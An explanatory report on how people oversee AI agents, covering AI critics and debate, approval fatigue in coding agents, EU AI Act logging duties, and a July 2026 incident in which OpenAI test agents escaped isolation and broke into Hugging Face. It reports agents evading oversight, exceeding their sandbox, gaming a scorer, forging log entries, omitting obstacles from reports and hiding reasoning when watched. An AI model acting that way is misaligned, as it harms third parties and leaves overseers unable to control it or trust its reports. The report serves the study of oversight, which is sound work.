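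AI help may work better when it gives arguments for and against each option instead of a single suggestion. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, had 450 people report illegal posts in a simulated social media feed and choose the German law that each post broke. One group saw a single AI suggestion with a reason, another saw the pros and cons of several laws, and a third had no help. For each person with AI help, the AI's output contained a planted error for one of the two illegal posts. On the posts with errors, people who saw the pros and cons chose the right law more often than people who saw one suggestion. The single suggestion saved time when it was correct, but people who saw it explained their reports no better than people with no help.

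Citing evidence isn't enough if people don't open it. Microsoft studied a display that listed an agent's requirements with links to the trace. People caught no more errors than before, but they were more confident when they missed one.

Sharing one AI summary among several reviewers may also make their opinions more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small test in which four people read the same AI critique of a research paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper is weak evidence, but a shared summary could lead several reviewers to miss the same things.

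Automatic error flags for agent logs have had even less testing. *XAGEN* (Wang, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that turns the log of a team of agents into a flowchart and has an AI judge score each output and give reasons. Eight people used it to repair two faulty workflows and preferred it to raw logs with a commercial dashboard. Several said that the judge quickly led them to the problem. The researchers measured only opinions, not how many errors people found or how long it took. Some participants copied the judge's reasons straight into their corrections, which saves time if the judge is right, but the study can't show what they would have done if the judge had been wrong.

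### Critics and debates

Another approach is to have an AI criticise the work under review. In 2024, OpenAI researchers tested CriticGPT, a model that points out flaws in another model's output. According to Jain and colleagues, it did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. The organisers of a large AI conference later tried AI-written reviews of research papers, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that people preferred them to human reviews for technical accuracy. But they complained that the AI had difficulty telling important problems from minor ones, which is the main thing a log filter has to do.

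In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. This could help the person judge correctly if exposing a false claim is easier than defending one. Short debates didn't help people in experiments from 2022, but experiments from 2023 and 2024 found gains when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Another 2024 study used weaker AI models as judges and found that debate had no consistent advantage over having them answer directly when they had the same information as the debaters.

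In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people hard questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. People were right 55 percent of the time alone and 71 percent after talking to an AI, which scored 75 percent by itself. Half of the participants first read the AI's arguments for both answers, which made them more accurate when the AI was wrong but not significantly more accurate overall. In a second study, people who researched an AI's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. The studies used old models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 series, and people might find it even harder to improve on a stronger model's answers.

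Debate also raised people's accuracy on disputed claims about Covid-19. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges reached 70.1 percent accuracy with debate. AI judges imitating people of various backgrounds were still more accurate, at 78.5 percent.

The largest recent test with people had more favourable results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 non-experts across five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Advice from a single AI made no significant difference (51.3 percent before, 48.8 after), but that adviser argued for the wrong answer half of the time, which a decent filter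 would not do. The best result came from combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, which raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting people discuss the question afterwards did not raise it further.

An accuracy of 57.6 percent is still not much better than tossing a coin. The debates also ran up to 600 words each, which takes two and a half minutes to read. At that length, reading debates on all 58 entries from the filter would take the person 145 minutes, longer than reading the entire log. Debate could be practical for the two or three entries that involve the most money.

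### Overseeing or ratifying

Some researchers would say that a person who reads what a filter selects is still overseeing the agent. Judges don't collect their own evidence, and the restaurant managers who acted on software alerts hadn't searched the sales records themselves. Deciding where to look can be a large part of the job. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, people asked to supervise an AI that graded students' tests began by regrading everything. They soon found they couldn't keep this up and proposed checking the cases most likely to matter, such as tests with no points or full points. The person may also know something the AI doesn't. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition the better judges of their own preferences. For example, the user may be the only one who knows that the appointment had to be in the afternoon.

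The opposing argument is that the person only ratifies what the AI has already decided, because they see only the entries it selected, described in its words. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a reviewer who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to it. Deferring may even be sensible, because if the AI is more accurate than the person, overruling it makes the result worse on average. A reviewer who learns from experience will therefore overrule it less and less. If the filter is faulty or deceptive, a reviewer who sees only its selections cannot find out.

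Which description fits depends on what the person does when the AI is wrong. A company can measure this by attaching false verdicts to a few entries whose status it already knows and counting how many the reviewer overturns. A reviewer who approves nearly all of them is ratifying the AI's verdicts. The results from Shi and colleagues suggest that seeing a verdict makes people more likely to do this. Evidence without a verdict seems to have less of this effect, at least for people new to the task.

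Even a reviewer who overturns every false verdict is checking only the entries the filter selected. To find problems the filter missed, they also have to read entries it passed over. In the example above, that means reading about 100 harmless-looking lines a day to find one missed problem about every two weeks, and a busy owner will be tempted to drop this part of the review first.

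## Deployed AI systems: who reads the logs, what the law asks and what incidents show

Most owners of AI agents rely on what the product shows them rather than on a filter and a daily random sample of the logs. The makers of the leading coding agents now let software decide whether to allow many actions that users used to approve themselves.

### What users check now

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users by default to approve its commands before it ran them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 97 percent of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, so this figure doesn't prove that users were careless.

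Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). The testers blocked six that auto mode allowed, so using both checks would have stopped 943.

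Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. They may have been getting tired or have learned that the requests were always harmless. They also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Someone reading a log at least knows that the task is to look for problems. In Microsoft's last study, people who knew this caught 54 percent of the wrong answers, although the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

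In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In October, it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, offers a similar mode. OpenAI says a second model checks any command that needs special permission and, if the command looks risky, blocks it or asks the user. In both products, the user mostly sees the actions that software has flagged.

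Users can still look back at a session. Developers can save their agents' logs, and some publish them on GitHub. But the customers Anthropic describes mainly review finished work. Engineers at Adobe receive completed pull requests (proposed changes to code), and research agents at Nuro work overnight and submit pull requests by morning. A pull request shows the proposed changes, but not every file the agent read or website it visited.

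Anthropic's published figures measure approvals and interruptions, not how often anyone opens the log of a finished session. Its February study suggests that people are less involved in harder work, with some form of human involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on highly complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving each one is less practical. An AI model made these classifications, and Anthropic can't see reviews its customers do elsewhere.

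People usually interrupt the agent for reasons other than stopping something dangerous. In 32 percent of interruptions, they were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it, which means much of this oversight depends on the agent detecting when it needs help.

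### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's rules on logs and human oversight apply only to AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education or credit assessment. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system, from deployers, who use it in their work. A small business that uses AI to sort job applications would have some duties under these rules, but a person who uses an agent privately to buy cat food is not a deployer and has none.

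| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically records events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes noticing anomalies, overriding its output and stopping it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
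| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Under Article 26, the business could not leave oversight to whoever happened to be free. But the Act doesn't specify a qualification, a minimum hit rate or how often anyone must read the logs. Under Article 14, overseers should also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. That awareness may not help much, since urging people to be especially attentive had no effect in Mackworth's experiments.

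These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reports. For high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices, the start date is now August 2, 2028. The delay was partly meant to give companies access to the necessary standards and guidelines first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

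Even six months may be too short for problems that people discover slowly. Vermont's landline customers noticed unauthorised charges at a rate of about 10 percent a month. At that rate, 53 percent of those affected would not have noticed after six months, when the company might delete the log.

Companies can keep the logs of ordinary agents for less time than that. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs longer for agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions, even if nobody has reported a problem. This would help people who find a false charge late, but would also leave more of their private information in storage.

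### Whether unread logs are still useful

Ben Green argued in 2022 that people can't provide the oversight that rules like these require. After surveying 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, Green concluded that the policies give a false sense of security and let agencies and software vendors avoid blame, because an official was supposedly in charge of each decision. Green proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

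A log may help hold people to account even if nobody reads it until something goes wrong. *Visibility into AI Agents* argues that investigators can use logs to connect an agent's behaviour to specific choices by its user. It also suggests that both the company running the agent and the companies whose tools it uses could keep logs. Investigators could then, for example, compare a shop's record of an order with the agent's.

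The reply works for harms that come to light in some other way, such as through a customer complaint, but it doesn't defend a rule that relies on a person to catch the problem. Recording the user's choices could also cause the unfairness that Green describes. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86 percent of the dangerous commands. If the commands had been real, the log would have recorded that a person authorised each one they approved. A company could use that record to blame the user, even though clicking "approve" doesn't prove that the user understood the command.

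### How long OpenAI took to notice

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they used an internal software library to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's technical report shows that people had noticed warning signs much earlier.

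| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet | The report describes no shutdown at this point |
| June 27 | A security alert led to agents in a hacking test and their message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary |
| July 5 | After an outage, they found that agents had gained administrator access | They took the system offline, rebuilt it, and resumed testing on July 7 |
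| July 19 | A security alert showed unusual activity on internal accounts | They investigated and stopped the test |
| July 20 | Their own agents were probably behind the Hugging Face break-in | They informed Hugging Face, which had already disclosed the break-in on July 16 |

OpenAI made the connection about nine days after the break-in began and 55 days after the first sighting of the message board. Responders had already opened the right records in June, found the message board and linked it to the right test, but they judged that the test could continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or its significance when they repaired the system in early July.

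A layperson could have noticed some of the same signs. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" Anyone who knew the agents were supposed to work separately would have had reason to ask about this. But most of the messages were strings of capital letters and technical abbreviations, and a layperson would have had little chance of judging how much access the agents had gained.

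OpenAI has since expanded its use of software that monitors agents' reasoning and actions. It says this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company is testing the software on an incident it already understands. The new procedure may matter more. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This reverses the default from June, when responders needed a reason to stop the test. The change should catch more real problems but also interrupt more harmless work.

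### What investigators could reconstruct

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents' behaviour. They worked through about 1,300 traces and more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Most traces were very long, often many millions of tokens. If they averaged only one million, reading them all would take one person about 68,000 hours, or 34 years of full-time work.

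The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They could also trace how the attack grew out of earlier projects and how one agent had handed its work to another.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported OpenAI's initial explanation that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the logs that the agents instead mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's technical report still describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. Different agents gave different reasons, so both explanations had some support.

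To check how complete their data was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. From this sample, they estimated that the traces covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board.

In at least 96 traces, or about 7 percent, an agent had made the log show a different command from the one that ran. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, says that all the false entries the investigators saw were easy-to-notice tests. In one, the command should have printed one word but the log showed another. The software searching for such entries missed several cases, and a more careful forgery would have been harder to detect. The investigators saw no agent succeed in changing the original traces afterward.

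The AI readers made mistakes too. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of traces. Together they wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators struggled to check. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was deceptive. The model reading the logs, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

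An owner who paid a few dollars for an AI summary of an agent's log would face the same problems and be less able to recognise them. Still, the investigators said that without AI they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had.

### The records an investigation needs

Ezell and colleagues list three kinds of records that investigators need to find out why an agent caused harm. The table applies their list to the mistaken monthly order of cat food.

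| Kind of record | Examples | What it could reveal about the order |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | The user's request, the pages the agent received, its reasoning and actions, and the time of each | Whether the request was ambiguous or the shop had already selected monthly delivery |
| System documentation and access | The model's version and settings, recent changes, and a way to run the same version again | Whether a recent update had made the agent more likely to accept a shop's default choices |
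| Information about tools | Permissions, error messages, and the contents of the shopping cart before and after | Whether the shop's site had changed the order or shown the agent an error |

Even the investigators at OpenAI lacked some of these records. The traces gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them and check their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. They also couldn't test whether the main model involved would behave the same way again, because OpenAI had taken the sensible precaution of shutting it down and had restricted access to it.

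A user who wants to know why an agent went wrong usually needs the company's help. The user may know which accounts the agent could access, but probably only the company knows how the model was trained or recently changed. Ezell and colleagues note that people who report a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation number, which lets the company find the log.

### Obstacles that the agent doesn't mention

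In November 2026 OpenAI reported that, in two tests, its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, failed more often than the previous model to mention obstacles to their work. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. Suppose the dentist's site fails to load its afternoon appointments, and the agent books 9:30 in the morning. A final message that mentions the error gives the user a reason to open the log, but a user who reads only "Appointment booked" may not learn about the morning booking until the reminder arrives.

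An agent's written reasoning may also become less informative. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra can deliberately leave incriminating information out of its reasoning, and seems more likely to do so when it suspects someone is watching. OpenAI wrote that this kind of control "reduces the trustworthiness" of the reasoning as a way to detect misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Investigators learned the motives of the agents in the July incident because the agents wrote openly about their plans to deceive the scorer. If agents in a future incident leave such plans out of their reasoning, investigators may have to infer motives from actions alone.

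The same model also seems to misbehave less. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the software that raised these flags relied partly on the models' written reasoning, some of the difference could be because GPT-6 Astra conceals misbehaviour better. Counting forbidden actions, whatever the model wrote about them, would be a more reliable test.

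### What changes an AI's behaviour

The agents in the July incident believed that an automatic scorer would read their traces and fail them if they had cheated, but no such check existed. Many had apparently impossible tasks, and instead of giving up, they looked for ways to make their cheating appear legitimate, so the expectation of review clearly led some agents to attempt concealment. In Ghosh's experiments, telling a model that someone would read the transcript made it cheat less. The belief may also have discouraged some agents in the July incident from cheating, but there was no comparison group to test this.

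In the hospital trial, an email stopped most employees from opening a patient's file again. An AI agent may not remember its last run, and its behaviour won't change after a reviewer finds a mistake unless someone corrects, retrains, restricts or withdraws it.

A new instruction can be a simple and very effective way to correct an agent. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into systems during the hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. An owner can do something similar by telling a shopping agent never to choose repeat deliveries, but the instruction works only if the agent receives it every time.

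Retraining can change a model more permanently, but normally only the company that controls the model can do it. Misconduct that goes undetected during training can get worse, because the model may be rewarded for it. OpenAI found that one agent had earned a reward by copying the reference program it was supposed to recreate, so training was teaching the model to cheat. When the company later searched its training logs, it found that cheating had increased over the training runs that led to the July incident.

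**Restriction** removes an agent's ability to do something, though a capable agent may find another way. OpenAI blocked the routes it had found in early July, and within days agents were using others. A company therefore needs to test a fix against new attempts. Anthropic did this with Apollo Research, an AI safety testing company, which tried to get dangerous actions past auto mode. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode, Apollo tried again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old version would have missed, but it missed about 2 percent of those the old version would have caught.

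**Withdrawal** stops a model from acting, but doesn't undo what it has already done. By July 23 OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the main model and closely related models, but it later found another version still in use, which it shut down on July 29. On July 19, agents running a different model had used code and key material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access. If the owner of the shopping agent deletes it after finding the mistaken order, the pet shop will keep sending cat food every month until someone cancels the subscription.
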